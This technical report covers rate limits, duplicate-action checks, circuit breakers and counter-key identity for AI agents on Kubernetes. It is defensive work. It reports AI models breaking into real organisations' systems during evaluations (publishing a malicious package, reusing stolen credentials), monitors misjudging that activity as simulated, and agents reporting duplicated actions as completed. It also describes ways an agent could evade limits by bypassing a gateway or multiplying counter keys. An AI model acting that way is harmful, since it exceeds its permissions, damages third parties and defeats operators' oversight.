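# Rate limits, duplicate-action checks and circuit breakers for AI agents on Kubernetes

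## What these controls do and the parts of Kubernetes they use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools. Companies now let agents send payments, place orders and restart servers. The usual access controls check whether an agent may use a given function with given arguments, but they check each action separately, so they cannot stop an agent that does something acceptable far too often. Three other controls address this problem. Rate limits count an agent's actions and cap how many it can take in a given period, duplicate-action checks block repeats of an action that should happen only once, and circuit breakers cut the agent off when its actions go wrong. Many agents run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers (packages that hold a program and what it needs to run). Kubernetes supplies some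 but not all of the parts these controls need.

### The agent loop

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design study for agents on Kubernetes, breaks the agent's loop into steps. The agent receives a goal, reasons over its context (the text the model has to work with), picks a tool and its arguments, and observes the result. It repeats this process until it judges that the goal is met. Each request to an outside function is a tool call, such as placing one order or restarting one service. The result of every call is added to the context and influences the agent's next choice. The model's own output ends the loop, so the number of rounds isn't limited in advance unless a developer adds a cap.

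In one of the study's worked examples, this goes wrong even though nobody breaks a rule. A service keeps failing because a database it depends on is broken. The agent has permission to restart the service, and trying that once is sensible. When the service fails again, the agent reads the new failure and restarts it again, and the outage gets worse. The harm comes from the number of restarts, which a checker can't count if it looks only at the current request.

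### Four ways that permitted actions add up to harm

"The agent did too much" can mean at least four things, and they call for different controls.

The simplest problem is a loop that never ends. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, define it as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective condition to stop it. They ran a static analyser on the source code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed by hand 68 such loops in 47 projects. One loop, in a project named bisheng, keeps calling the model until a reply contains no tool request. It adds every reply to the message history, so each round sends the model a longer text. Popular agent frameworks offer caps on the number of rounds, but no effective cap covered any of the 68 loops.

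That is under one percent of the projects, though it is probably an undercount, since the analyser finds only loops that are visible in the code and misses agents that keep working without making progress. The harm was also mostly wasted money, as 65 of the 68 loops could increase the bill for model use, which is a different problem from repeating an order. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes*, a practitioners' account of an agent that diagnoses outages, describes a milder case in operation, where one long reasoning loop held resources that other investigations needed. The team now stops simple investigations after at most eight rounds.

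A retry that repeats an action is a much smaller event, often a single extra call. Suppose an agent sends a payment and gets no answer. It can't tell whether the payment failed or went through and only the confirmation was lost. If it tries again, it may pay twice; if it gives up, it may not have paid at all. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated episodes to study faults of this sort. In 90% of the episodes where an agent had duplicated an action, it reported the task as completed, so an operator who relies on the agent's report will usually not learn of the duplicate.

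Exact repetition is fairly easy to detect. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) converts the name and arguments of each tool call into a short fingerprint and compares it with those of the 20 most recent calls. This catches an agent stuck repeating one command. It can't reliably identify a duplicate payment, because a customer may really owe the same amount twice, and a retried payment with a reworded memo has a different fingerprint.

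An agent can also take too many actions even when each one is distinct and valid. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) tested this case with 500 requests to transfer money, each with a risk score low enough to pass. A checker with no record of earlier requests approved all 500. Another checker, which used the same scoring formula but kept a record, let 2 run unattended, began escalating requests at the third, and was refusing them by the eleventh. This difference follows more from the set-up than from any merit of the product, because a checker with no record must give the same answer to all 500 requests if they have the same score. The experiment does not address whether 2 was the right place to stop.

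Several valid actions can together cause problems other than excess. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with violations that a checker can recognise only by relating an action to earlier ones, such as sending out a file that an earlier step built from raw invoice data. Counting transfers will not catch this violation, because a single transfer is enough to commit it.

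Finally, one agent can trigger another. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a researcher deliberately caused this by telling two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers measure model use). Flux also set up a scheduled job, with no end date, to look for new messages from Ash. In an earlier attempt, the same pair stopped by themselves after about six minutes. But developers do leave conversations among several agents without a limit on turns, and these made up 14 of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed.

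The exchange between Ash and Flux was also slow, averaging under 7,000 tokens a day. A single simple investigation uses 15,000 or more, according to InfoQ, so any rate limit high enough for ordinary work would have allowed the exchange.

### What each control adds

A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can perform per unit of time. It doesn't cap the total, because an agent limited to *r* actions a minute can still perform *r* × *t* actions in *t* minutes. The limit slows the agent so that somebody has time to notice a problem.

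A quota caps a running total, such as orders, tokens or money per day. It would have stopped Ash and Flux if it had covered their whole exchange rather than a single day. With a rate limit of *r* per minute and a daily quota *Q* both in force, an agent can do at most the smaller of *r* × *t* and *Q* in the first *t* minutes of the day (slightly more if the rate limit allows bursts). The rate limit therefore limits the damage in the first few minutes, before the total reaches the quota.

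Neither helps with one payment made twice, because two payments fall well below any cap that allows normal business. A duplicate check compares an action with earlier ones and refuses to execute it again if it was meant to happen only once. The check must distinguish a repeat from a new action that happens to look the same, which is the hard part.

A circuit breaker blocks further actions once some condition holds, which need not be a count, and lets them through again only under a stated rule. In Podala Narasimha's design, repeated failed repairs of the same object cut the agent off and hand the incident to a person. This would end the pointless restarts in the database example even if the agent still had quota left. A rate limit would refuse a restart now and allow it a minute later, whether or not restarting had helped before.

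The term "circuit breaker" also refers to a halt in stock exchange trading after prices fall by a set amount. In research on language models, it refers to a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when the model begins to produce harmful output.

### The parts of Kubernetes

The Kubernetes overview divides a cluster into a control plane, which manages the cluster, and one or more worker nodes, the machines that run the software. In the control plane, the API server receives requests to read or change the cluster. When an agent restarts a service on Kubernetes, its request reaches the API server.

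Software on a cluster runs in pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as the smallest unit that Kubernetes deploys. A pod holds one container, or several that run side by side and share a network address and storage. A service that has to handle more load, or survive the loss of a machine, runs as several identical pods, called replicas. A count that one replica keeps in its own memory covers only the calls that reached that replica.

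Controllers keep the desired number of pods running. The Kubernetes *ReplicaSet* controller replaces any pod that someone deletes or that stops for another reason, such as the failure of its machine. This suits a web shop but is awkward for a misbehaving agent. When an operator deletes the agent's pod, the controller starts a new one from the same template. It also replaces a pod that was doing the counting, and the new pod starts with an empty memory.

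A ServiceAccount is an account for software rather than for a person. It gives a program what Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* calls "a distinct identity", which the program proves with the account's credentials. A ServiceAccount's name must be unique within its namespace, which is a division of the cluster, but Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* notes that accounts in different namespaces can have identical names. A counter that uses only the name would therefore add together the actions of unrelated agents whose accounts share a name.

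Admission control is a set of checks on requests to the Kubernetes API server. Kubernetes runs them after confirming who sent the request and that the sender is allowed to make it, and before storing the result. Fernandez uses this as the pattern for checking all agent actions. The comparison is fair, but Kubernetes admission control covers only the cluster itself. It checks changes an agent makes to servers through the API server, but not an agent's share purchases, because those orders go to a broker instead.

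Such an agent needs a check somewhere else, usually in a gateway, which is a server between agents and their tools that can identify, count, refuse and log each tool call. Kubernetes has no built-in gateway of this kind, but it can run one like any other service. It does provide network policies, which are rules about which connections pods may open or accept. If the network layer enforces these policies, an operator can use them to ensure that an agent's pod can reach its tools only through the gateway.

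### The trading example

One example illustrates all of this. A firm runs a single trading agent in its own pod, with its own ServiceAccount. The agent reads prices and the firm's current holdings, decides whether to buy or sell, and sends each order as a tool call to a gateway. The gateway passes the order to a broker, which executes it and returns the result through the gateway. The agent has permission to place these orders, and the firm would accept any one of them on its own.

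The gateway runs as four replicas behind one address. Two orders sent a second apart may reach different replicas, and a controller may replace any replica at any time.

Each of the four failures can occur here. If the holdings page lags, the agent may buy, see no change in the holdings, and buy again in an endless loop, with each order looking reasonable given what the agent has read. If the broker executes an order but its response is lost, the agent may send the order again. The agent may also make many small purchases, each with its own justification, that together leave the firm with far more of one stock than it wants. The fourth failure requires a second agent, perhaps one that offsets the risk of whatever the trading agent buys. Each agent's trades then change the holdings that the other reads, so the two can keep triggering each other's trades all day.

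### Assuming nothing about what the model intends

A firm should instruct its agent to be careful to help prevent these problems, but instructions and better training only lower the chance of a bad action. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and all the text that enters the context, including text written by strangers. The approach here therefore starts from Podala Narasimha's principle that every control must hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent. The coding agent's fingerprint check fails this standard because it runs inside the agent. When it finds a loop, it can add guidance to the conversation, which works only if the model follows it.

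Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, tested policies that restrict an agent to the permitted sequences of tool calls for its task, without relying on the model's cooperation. Even with the agent fully hijacked, the policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in one benchmark, AgentDojo, and 62–85% in another, Toolathlon. Agents under the policies stayed within a few percent of the usefulness of unconstrained agents. Because the policies restrict the sequence of calls rather than their number, these results provide little evidence of how well a rate limit would work. They do suggest that controls designed for a hijacked agent need not make the agent useless.

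A gateway that ignores the agent's reasons will also refuse a burst of orders that the agent had good reason to send. Someone then has to intervene or accept the missed trades.

The same assumption covers errors as well as attacks. One of the threats Podala Narasimha lists involves no adversary, only a mistaken model or a feedback loop. Podala Narasimha judges runaway loops to be the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary. The study offers no measurements to support this ranking, though Hou and colleagues found loops in ordinary projects, which lends it some support. The trading agent may buy too much because somebody planted an instruction in a news item, or because it misread a table of holdings. In both cases, the gateway can refuse the next order before anyone works out the cause.

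## Putting the check where every action must pass

The gateway in the trading example can refuse only the orders that reach it. If the agent can also connect to the broker directly, the gateway won't count those orders or apply its limits to them. Podala Narasimha therefore adopts complete mediation, a security principle from the 1970s. Under this principle, actions can leave the agent only through a channel that authenticates the sender, checks the arguments and logs the call.

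A firm could put its check in five places.

| Place | What a check there can inspect | Can the agent avoid it? | Record of earlier actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | The task, the context and each call | Yes, if it can run code or send its own requests | Usually lost when the program restarts |
| A proxy in the agent's pod | Requests that pass through the proxy | Often, because the two containers share a network | Covers one pod |
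| A shared gateway | Sender, tool and arguments of each call | Only if another route to the tool exists | Covers all agents, if the replicas share their counts |
| The Kubernetes API server | Requests to the cluster | Not when it changes objects in the cluster | None in the built-in admission policies; a custom program can add one |
| The receiving service | Every request it receives, by any route | Not if it wants that service to act | Covers that service only |

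### Comparing the five places

A check inside the agent's own program has the most information and is the easiest to install. ai-tool-guard's *Rate Limiting*, the documentation of a small library, describes a limiter that records when the program called each tool and how many calls are still running. Once a tool reaches its limit, the library either refuses the next call or holds it until a slot is free. This may be enough for an agent that loops by mistake, but an agent that can run code can send requests without going through the library.

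A proxy in a second container of the same pod is separate from the agent's program, so a bug in the agent is less likely to disable it. However, Kubernetes network policies apply to whole pods, so a rule that lets the proxy reach the broker also lets the agent reach it directly. The firm can reduce this problem by giving the broker's key only to the proxy's container, because the broker will reject an order that comes without a key. Each proxy counts only the orders from its own pod, so if the firm runs three copies of the agent, each copy has its own full allowance.

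A shared gateway runs in separate pods from the agent, so a network policy can let the gateway reach the tools and block the agent from reaching them directly. The gateway can also count calls across several agents. It has less information about the task than the agent's own program does, unless the agent sends a task label with each call, and a hijacked agent can send a false label.

The Kubernetes API server handles every change to the cluster's objects, whichever tool or script the agent uses. But an agent with cloud provider credentials can also disrupt the cluster by shutting down a machine through the provider's own interface, which bypasses the API server.

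A check in the receiving service is the hardest to avoid, because nothing happens until that service acts. The broker can count orders from the gateway, a forgotten script or someone with a stolen key, but not orders that the agent places with another broker. If all the firm's orders arrive under one account, the broker also can't tell which agent sent them. The firm has to accept whatever limits the broker offers, which may be loose. Splunk, which sells log-search software, has added rate limits to its tool server as a test feature. An administrator can cap the calls per minute to each tool and to all tools together. However, Splunk's *Beta feature* notes that no limits apply by default and that each node (server) counts separately, so a client whose calls reach several nodes can exceed the configured limit.

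The gateway is therefore the best place for most firms to keep the main count of an agent's actions, with the receiving service's limits as a backstop. This probably applies even to an agent that only changes servers, although Kubernetes already has features with names like "quota" and "rate limit".

### What the built-in Kubernetes controls limit

A ResourceQuota caps what exists in a namespace at one time, such as the number of pods or the total memory they request. Kubernetes' *Policies* explains that the control plane rejects a request that would exceed the cap, and that finished pods don't count towards the pod limit. Suppose the quota allows ten pods and an agent restarts a three-pod service forty times. New pods replace the old ones, so the total stays well below ten and the control plane never rejects a restart for exceeding the quota.

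A quota on objects that remain after use comes closer to a running total. The Kubernetes documentation suggests capping the number of Jobs, which each run a task to completion, in case a faulty schedule keeps creating them. If each of an agent's actions created a Job and the agent had no permission to delete Jobs, this cap would limit the agent's total actions. However, the agent could take more actions whenever somebody deleted finished Jobs, and the cap couldn't set an hourly limit.

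API Priority and Fairness protects the Kubernetes API server from overload. According to Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness*, the server sorts requests into priority levels and gives each level a number of seats. A request occupies one or more seats while the server works on it. When a level has no free seats, further requests either wait in a queue or fail with status code 429 ("Too Many Requests"). The server also divides the seats fairly among clients at the same level, so that one busy client doesn't crowd out the others.

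This control limits how many requests run at once, which does little to limit how many actions an agent takes in an hour. An agent that sends restarts one after another never has more than one request in progress. If each request takes a tenth of a second, the agent can send 36,000 an hour. The control also does not apply to some long-running requests, including commands that a client runs inside a container.

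Kubernetes (2026), in the announcement of version 1.37, says that the API server now also returns a 429 for some expensive requests to list or watch objects, and advises clients to wait before they try again. A 429 from the API server therefore means that the server is short of capacity, not that an agent has restarted something too often.

The EventRateLimit plugin applies a true rate limit, but only to requests to store Events, which are short records of things that happen in the cluster, such as a container failing to start. A sample configuration from Kubernetes allows each user 10 such requests a second, with a burst of 50. The plugin doesn't count requests to restart or delete a service. As of version 1.36, it was still an alpha feature and off by default. It also keeps its counters in a cache of limited size, and according to Kubernetes, a counter that drops out of the cache comes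 back with a full allowance.

The EventRateLimit plugin does not limit the rate of agents' changes to the cluster. Palo Alto Networks' *The admission control plugin EventRateLimit is not set misconfiguration detected in code*, a rule for checking configuration files, begins by describing the plugin's effect as a limit on the rate at which the API server accepts requests. An operator who turned the plugin on for that reason could wrongly believe that it limited agents' changes.

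A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy is more useful, because it can check what an agent is trying to change. The operator writes an expression, for example that a service may have at most five pods, and the API server evaluates it for each matching request. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* lists the information that an expression can use:

- the object before and after the change
- the attributes of the request, including who sent it
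- the namespace
- the sender's permissions
- a parameter object that the operator supplies

There is no record of past requests on this list, so if the policy allows the first restart it will normally allow the fortieth.

An operator could work around this with a separate program that counts restarts and writes the count into the parameter object. The policy could then refuse further restarts once the count was too high, but any requests that arrived before the program updated the object would still get through.

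A better option is an admission webhook, a separate program that the API server calls before it accepts a change. The program can look up external data, so a firm could write one that consults a database of the agent's earlier actions. This would be a real action counter for the cluster, but somebody has to build and run it. According to Kubernetes' documentation, a later check may still reject the request. If the webhook has already counted the restart, it needs a way to correct its total. It also can't count reads, because admission control never handles them.

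All of these controls work on requests to the API server, so none of them applies to the trading agent's orders.

### A reference architecture

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design shows how to combine a gateway with the Kubernetes controls. It is for agents that operate a cluster, but most of it would also apply to the trading agent.

The design first blocks the agents' routes around the gateway. The agents run in their own namespace, where a network policy allows outgoing connections only to the cluster's DNS service, the gateway, and the model provider, so they can't connect to the API server or the rest of the internet.

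The exception for the model provider has to use the provider's host name because its IP addresses change, but standard Kubernetes network policies can't match host names. Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes services offer host-name rules. On Amazon's, the operator needs to install Cilium, an open-source network layer, or force the traffic through a proxy.

Next, the design moves the credentials from the agents to tool servers in another namespace. Each server has only the permissions for its own job. One can make certain changes to the cluster, and another can only propose changes for a person to review. An agent that never has a credential can't leak it or use it to bypass the tool servers.

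For each tool call, the gateway identifies the agent and the user it is working for, then sends the tool's name and arguments to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules. The gateway also applies rate limits per agent, tool and session, and budgets per agent and session. It can forward a call, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves.

The study follows one request through the system, starting when a payments service produces errors. One agent reads the logs and passes a summary to another, which asks to restart the service. The gateway holds the request because restarts in production require approval. When an engineer approves that exact call, the gateway forwards it to a tool server, which sends it to the Kubernetes API server. The API server checks the tool server's permissions and runs the admission policies before it accepts the change.

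These admission policies are the second check. They should still work if someone misconfigures the gateway, or if an attacker obtains a credential and bypasses the gateway. The study's sample policy forbids agents from deleting certain workloads or scaling them to zero.

As printed, though, the sample policy would not apply to requests that take the normal route. It covers only accounts in the "agents" namespace, but in this design the tool servers send the requests, from accounts in a different namespace. Elsewhere the study calls for policies that match both agent and tool accounts, so this looks like an oversight in the example rather than a flaw in the design. The operator can fix it by adding the tool servers' accounts to the policy's condition.

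Model calls have a similar problem. The study gives each agent a budget for model tokens, but its sample network policy lets the agents connect directly to the model provider, and the gateway can't count tokens in traffic that doesn't pass through it. The study mentions routing model calls through the gateway as an option. An operator who wants a token budget should do that and block direct connections to the provider.

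In the trading firm's version, one tool server would hold the broker's key, and only its pod would have a route to the broker. But the firm would lose the second check, so it would have to add another to the tool server or rely on the broker's own limits.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how many attacks the design would stop or how much delay it would add. The evaluation consists of a table that matches threats to controls and four scenarios worked through on paper. Podala Narasimha also proposes experiments, including one that disables the upper layers to test whether the lower layer still prevents the harm. That experiment would probably have exposed the gap in the sample policy. The design sensibly combines familiar parts, but nobody has yet published evidence of how well it works as a whole.

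### What a gateway can count

Podala Narasimha names agentgateway as one program that could fill the gateway's role. The open-source project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, in 2026. The foundation's *Designing agentgateway* (2026) describes the project as a single gateway for tool calls, messages between agents, model calls and ordinary web traffic. This is convenient for an operator who wants to limit both an agent's actions and its spending on the model, but the two limits work differently.

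Agentgateway supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The simplest rate limit runs inside each replica of the gateway and counts web requests rather than tool calls. According to agentgateway's *Rate limiting for MCP*, a client that connects, lists the tools and calls one sends three requests. The documentation's example sets a limit of 5 requests a second plus a burst of 10, which allows 15 at the start. The test client completes five tool calls before the gateway begins to refuse requests.

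This limit can allow a burst of more than five orders. The test client reconnects for every call, but a real agent may stay connected, using about two requests to get started and leaving the other 13 for orders. It is safest to assume that every permitted request could be an order. A steady 5 requests a second would then allow 18,000 orders an hour, far more than a cautious firm would want.

To limit orders specifically, the gateway has to inspect the contents of each request. The operator can give agentgateway a short expression that extracts the type of operation and the name of the tool. The gateway sends these to a separate rate limit service, which keeps its counts in a Redis database so that all replicas of the gateway can share them. The documentation's example allows 3 calls a minute to each of two expensive tools and 10 a minute to every other tool. Listing the tools doesn't count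 toward these limits. The example counts all agents' calls together, so a firm that wants a limit per agent has to add the agent's identity to the counter key.

For model calls, agentgateway can count tokens as well as requests. agentgateway's *Global rate limiting* includes a budget of 100 tokens per user per day, kept small so that a tester can use it up quickly. A token budget works well against the endless loops that Hou and colleagues found, where the main harm was the bill for model use, but it is a poor way to limit orders because the model needs only a few tokens to request an order of any size.

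The documentation lists only two units, requests and tokens. A cap on the dollar value of an agent's daily orders therefore needs separate code, most naturally in the tool server that sends the orders to the broker.

The rate limit service in these examples comes from Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy. The service is a separate program with its own protocol, so an Envoy-based gateway can use the same shared counters. A buyer should check whether the gateway can pass the tool's name to the service. Without the name, the service can't distinguish an order from a request for the list of tools, so the operator can set only one limit for both.

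Some agentgateway configurations could give an agent a looser limit than the operator intended. One example in the documentation counts requests by a user name that the client puts in a header. The gateway lets a request through if the header is missing, and it starts a new counter for each new name. A hijacked agent could exploit either behaviour, so the name should come from a credential that the gateway has verified.

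The documentation states that a limit on a particular route takes precedence over the gateway-wide limit, even though it also calls the gateway-wide limit "a hard backstop across all traffic". If one team sets a limit of 50,000 requests a minute on its own route, a gateway-wide limit of 10,000 no longer protects that route. The firm therefore needs to control who can change route policies as well as who can change the gateway's policy.

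### When another route is open by mistake

A gateway with the right limits can still fail to contain an agent if the network around it is open. Anthropic had this network problem in some tests of its Claude models' hacking skills. In July 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that the models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

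In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a machine in a fictional scenario. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a configuration error left it connected to the internet, although the prompt stated that the model had no internet access.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's assessment in September, the model set out to upload a package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Registering required an email address, and the model tried to find money for a phone number so that it could get an address. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

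The prompt in these tests described a barrier that didn't exist. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is plausible, since a model without a connection can't upload anything. It also found that Mythos 5 discounted strong evidence that it was on the real internet, so the model's judgement didn't make up for the missing barrier.

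Reviewing the models' actions afterward was also a weak substitute. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August, after an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. These missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. A network block doesn't depend on interpreting that reasoning.

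These incidents are limited evidence about business agents and can't be used to estimate how often a trading agent would look for a way around its gateway. The models were instructed to hack something, they ran without the safeguards of the released products, and each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Newer models also took a severely harmful action less often in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, about 30% of the time compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

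Still, rate limits put the agent in a situation somewhat like those tests. When the gateway refuses an order, the agent can't complete its task by the permitted route. If an old broker key is still in a configuration file and the network allows a direct connection, the agent may find both and keep placing orders directly with the broker. The gateway's log would show that the agent had stopped at its limit, even though it was still placing orders.

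On Kubernetes, a firm can leave a route around the check open without any warning. The API server accepts and stores a network policy even if the cluster's network layer doesn't enforce such policies, so the rule appears in the configuration while the route it is supposed to block stays open. An operator can test for this by trying to connect to the broker from the agent's own pod.

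## Deciding what counts as one agent

A gateway counts actions by counter key, a label that determines which total each action is added to. If the firm allows 60 orders an hour per key, an agent that can obtain five keys can place 300 an hour. The key therefore has to come from something the agent can't choose or create more of, which rules out a user name in a header written by the client. Unrelated agents also need separate keys, because an agent that shares a key can use up the others' allowance.

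### What can serve as an identity

The easiest label is the caller's network address, as in one of agentgateway's examples. But when a controller replaces a crashed pod, the new pod normally gets a new address, so the agent gets a fresh allowance. And agents that connect through a shared proxy all have the same address.

An API key can outlast a pod, but it identifies whoever holds it, so an agent that finds a second key in a configuration file gains a second allowance. *Control AI spend with per-application token rate limiting*, by Connors, Howard and Hu, points out that when a company's applications share one key, one faulty application can exhaust the quota for all of them, and the operator can't easily find out which one did it. Giving each application its own key avoids this, but somebody then has to issue, deliver and replace all those keys.

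A ServiceAccount avoids this work because Kubernetes issues the credentials. The operator still has to assign the accounts, because Kubernetes gives any pod without one the default account of its namespace, and unrelated agents can end up sharing it. Podala Narasimha therefore gives every agent its own account and never uses the default. The operator also has to deny agents permission to create pods or accounts, or they could give themselves new identities.

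Kubernetes can also identify individual pods. When a ServiceAccount token is bound to a pod, it includes the pod's name and unique ID. Both are useful in logs, but the ID makes a poor counter key because a replacement pod gets a new one.

Certificates offer stronger proof of the same identity. The usual standard is SPIFFE, in which an issuing service checks where a program is running and gives it a short-lived certificate containing its name. The program and the gateway check each other's certificates when they open an encrypted connection (mutual TLS), so the gateway can verify the caller without a shared secret. In common Kubernetes set-ups, though, the name in the certificate comes from the ServiceAccount, so the gateway can't use it to tell apart two agents that share an account.

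In *Agent Identity and Access Management*, Posta objects to this with an example similar to this report's, in which a trading agent runs as four replicas under one ServiceAccount. One replica starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. while the other three behave differently, and an auditor can't tell from the certificate which replica did it. Posta proposes giving each replica its own identity. That makes sense for the log, but if the gateway also used these identities as counter keys, the four replicas would have four allowances, and adding six more replicas would raise the number to ten. The firm can log each replica separately and still count orders under the shared name.

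A certificate also covers only one connection. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity technologies for agents, notes that a call may pass through several programs before reaching a tool, and that anything beyond the first encrypted connection can't identify the original caller.

A signed task identifier is a token that a trusted service signs when a task starts and that accompanies every call made for that task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that such a token specify the person the agent is working for, the task, the permitted tools, the budget and an expiry time. An agent can't alter the token without invalidating the signature.

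An agent might use a copy of another agent's task token and spend that task's allowance. One defence is to tie each token to its agent's certificate, as Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes. An agent working on several tasks at once could still count an order against the wrong task's allowance, so the token is a poor substitute for a limit on the agent itself.

The certificate and the token therefore work best together. In Red Hat's demonstration, *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents*, certificates identify the calling service, and signed tokens identify the user and agent it is calling for. The standards are still unsettled. *AIP* (2026) reviewed four draft internet standards and found that none combined delegation that can be narrowed at each step, support for several agent protocols, and a record of who delegated what. *AIP* proposes its own protocol, so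 its review may overstate the gaps. The payments company Block already uses SPIFFE certificates with signed tokens in production, according to *AI Identity*.

### A limit tied to a certificate

Connors and colleagues show how a certificate can serve as the key for a rate limit counter on Azure Kubernetes Service. A network add-on automatically gives each application a certificate. Agentgateway ends the encrypted connection itself, so it can read the caller's identity from the certificate, and it passes part of that identity to the rate limit service. Only the gateway holds the key for the model provider.

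The demonstration allows 100 model tokens a minute, so a tester can exceed the limit by asking for a few haiku. The gateway then rejects that application's requests until the minute is over, while applications with their own budgets can continue.

The article calls this a limit per application, but the expression in the configuration reads only the namespace from the certificate, so two applications in the same namespace would share the 100 tokens. In Podala Narasimha's design, all the agents run in one namespace, so they would share one budget. Adding the ServiceAccount to the key would give each agent its own budget. The key should still include the namespace, because accounts in different namespaces can have the same name.

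The same key would also work for orders, if the operator counted calls to the order tool instead of model tokens.

### When many agents share a pod

All of this assumes that each agent has its own pods, which is no longer always true. Kagent is an open-source platform for running agents on Kubernetes, and version 1.0 came out in November 2026. In *Announcing kagent 1.0 GA*, Posta (2026) explains that agents spend most of their time waiting for a model, a tool or a person, while their pods continue to hold memory and processor capacity. Posta's employer, Solo.io, sells an enterprise version of kagent, but anyone running thousands of mostly idle agents has this problem.

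Kagent 1.0 runs agents on a layer called Agent Substrate. Each session becomes an actor with its own isolated environment, saved state and identity. When an actor goes idle, Substrate saves it to storage and frees the pod for another actor. On the next message, it loads the actor into any available pod from a shared pool. *Why sandboxing your agent is not enough* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes running six agents on a single pod this way, as long as no two need to work at once.

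The pod's certificate now identifies the pool but, as *What 'is' Agent Identity?*, another Solo.io article, notes, it contains nothing about the agent inside. If the gateway used this certificate as its counter key, the six agents would share one allowance. Kubernetes can't identify the agent either. CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* (2026) explains that Kubernetes has objects for the pools and for the templates that define the actors, but none for an individual actor. The gateway therefore has to get the actor's identity from Substrate, which tracks where each actor is running.

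A per-actor counter doesn't reset when the actor moves between pods, because the actor keeps its identity. But kagent's *Secure platform for managing AI agents on Kubernetes* says that each chat with an agent runs as its own actor. The count would start from zero in every new chat, so anyone who opened ten chats would get ten allowances.

The Solo.io article separates the identity of the template, which an operator writes rules about, from the identity of the actor, which shows which actor took a particular action. An actor may have fewer permissions than its template but never more. The main rate limit should likewise apply to the template, with a smaller limit for each actor if one chat shouldn't use up the whole allowance. In the article's example, the actor's identity includes the template's name, so a gateway could read the keys for both limits from it.

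### When one agent starts others

Some agents divide a task among helper agents. If each helper has its own identity and allowance, the first agent can raise its limit by starting more helpers. The gateway therefore needs a key that stays the same however many agents work on the task.

AgentCore, AWS's hosted platform for agents, keeps track of which session a tool call belongs to. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, an application sends a session identifier with its first request. The gateway puts it and the original caller's identity into a token that AWS signs. When the agent calls a tool through the gateway, the platform exchanges the token for a new one with the same session and caller. The tool call then counts toward the original session, and the agent's code never handles the identifier. This works only within one AWS account and region, but a firm could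 build something similar on Kubernetes.

The chain is weakest at its start, where the application chooses the identifier and can get fresh limits by choosing a new one. For the trading firm, a trusted scheduler should create each task and its identifier, and the gateway should refuse orders without an identifier. AgentCore refuses requests without a session identifier if the gateway has rules that depend on a session's history.

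The firm also has to decide whose limits a helper's actions count toward. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* describes two cases. If the agent exchanges the user's token for one that still names the user, its calls count toward that user's limits. If it obtains a token in its own name, the user's limits don't apply to its calls, and the operator needs a separate limit for the agent.

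### Choosing the counter key

Once the gateway can verify who is acting, the operator can count requests by agent, session, originating task, tool, account or some combination. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation in most cases. That suits a customer who talks to a banking assistant, but a trading agent may work all day without a conversation. Counting by originating task suits the trading agent better, because a task such as rebalancing a portfolio should need a fairly predictable number of orders. Starting a new session for every request would make session counts useless, because each would stop at one.

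A counter for each tool protects the tool from overload, but one busy agent can use up the allowance for everyone. A counter for each brokerage account is closer to what the firm cares about, because the account bears the loss whichever agent caused it.

Combining several labels gives a narrower key. Fernandez tested such a key in the Agent Control Protocol (ACP), which gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. By default, ACP approves requests that score below 40, sends those from 40 to 69 to a person, and refuses the rest. An agent's recent activity can raise the score.

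In one experiment, a transfer involving a sensitive resource scored 50 when the agent had no history, so ACP would have sent it to a person. The agent then made eleven harmless reads of public data and requested the same transfer. ACP's older rules added 20 points if an agent had made more than ten requests of any kind in the past minute, so the transfer scored 70. ACP refused it, although the reads had nothing to do with moving money.

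Fernandez then changed the key for this rule to the agent, the capability (the kind of action) and the resource together. The reads no longer affected the transfer, which scored 50 again. Eleven repeats of the same kind of request on one resource still produced a score of 85 and a refusal, as they had under the old rules. Both experiments apply fixed scoring rules to a scripted sequence, so they show that the fault existed and that the new key removed it. They don't measure how often the fault would affect real agents.

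The drawback of the narrower key is that an agent can spread its actions over many counters. In another of Fernandez's tests, an agent requested ten identical transfers, and ACP sent three to a person and refused or blocked the other seven. When the agent changed the account slightly each time, the rule against repeats never applied and all ten went to a person.

A trading firm that counted orders by agent, tool and stock would have the same problem. With a limit of 5 orders per stock, an agent could place 1,000 orders across 200 stocks. Narrow keys also need more storage. Fernandez's revised version compromises by counting requests narrowly but adding up refusals across everything the agent does.

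### What many identities can do together

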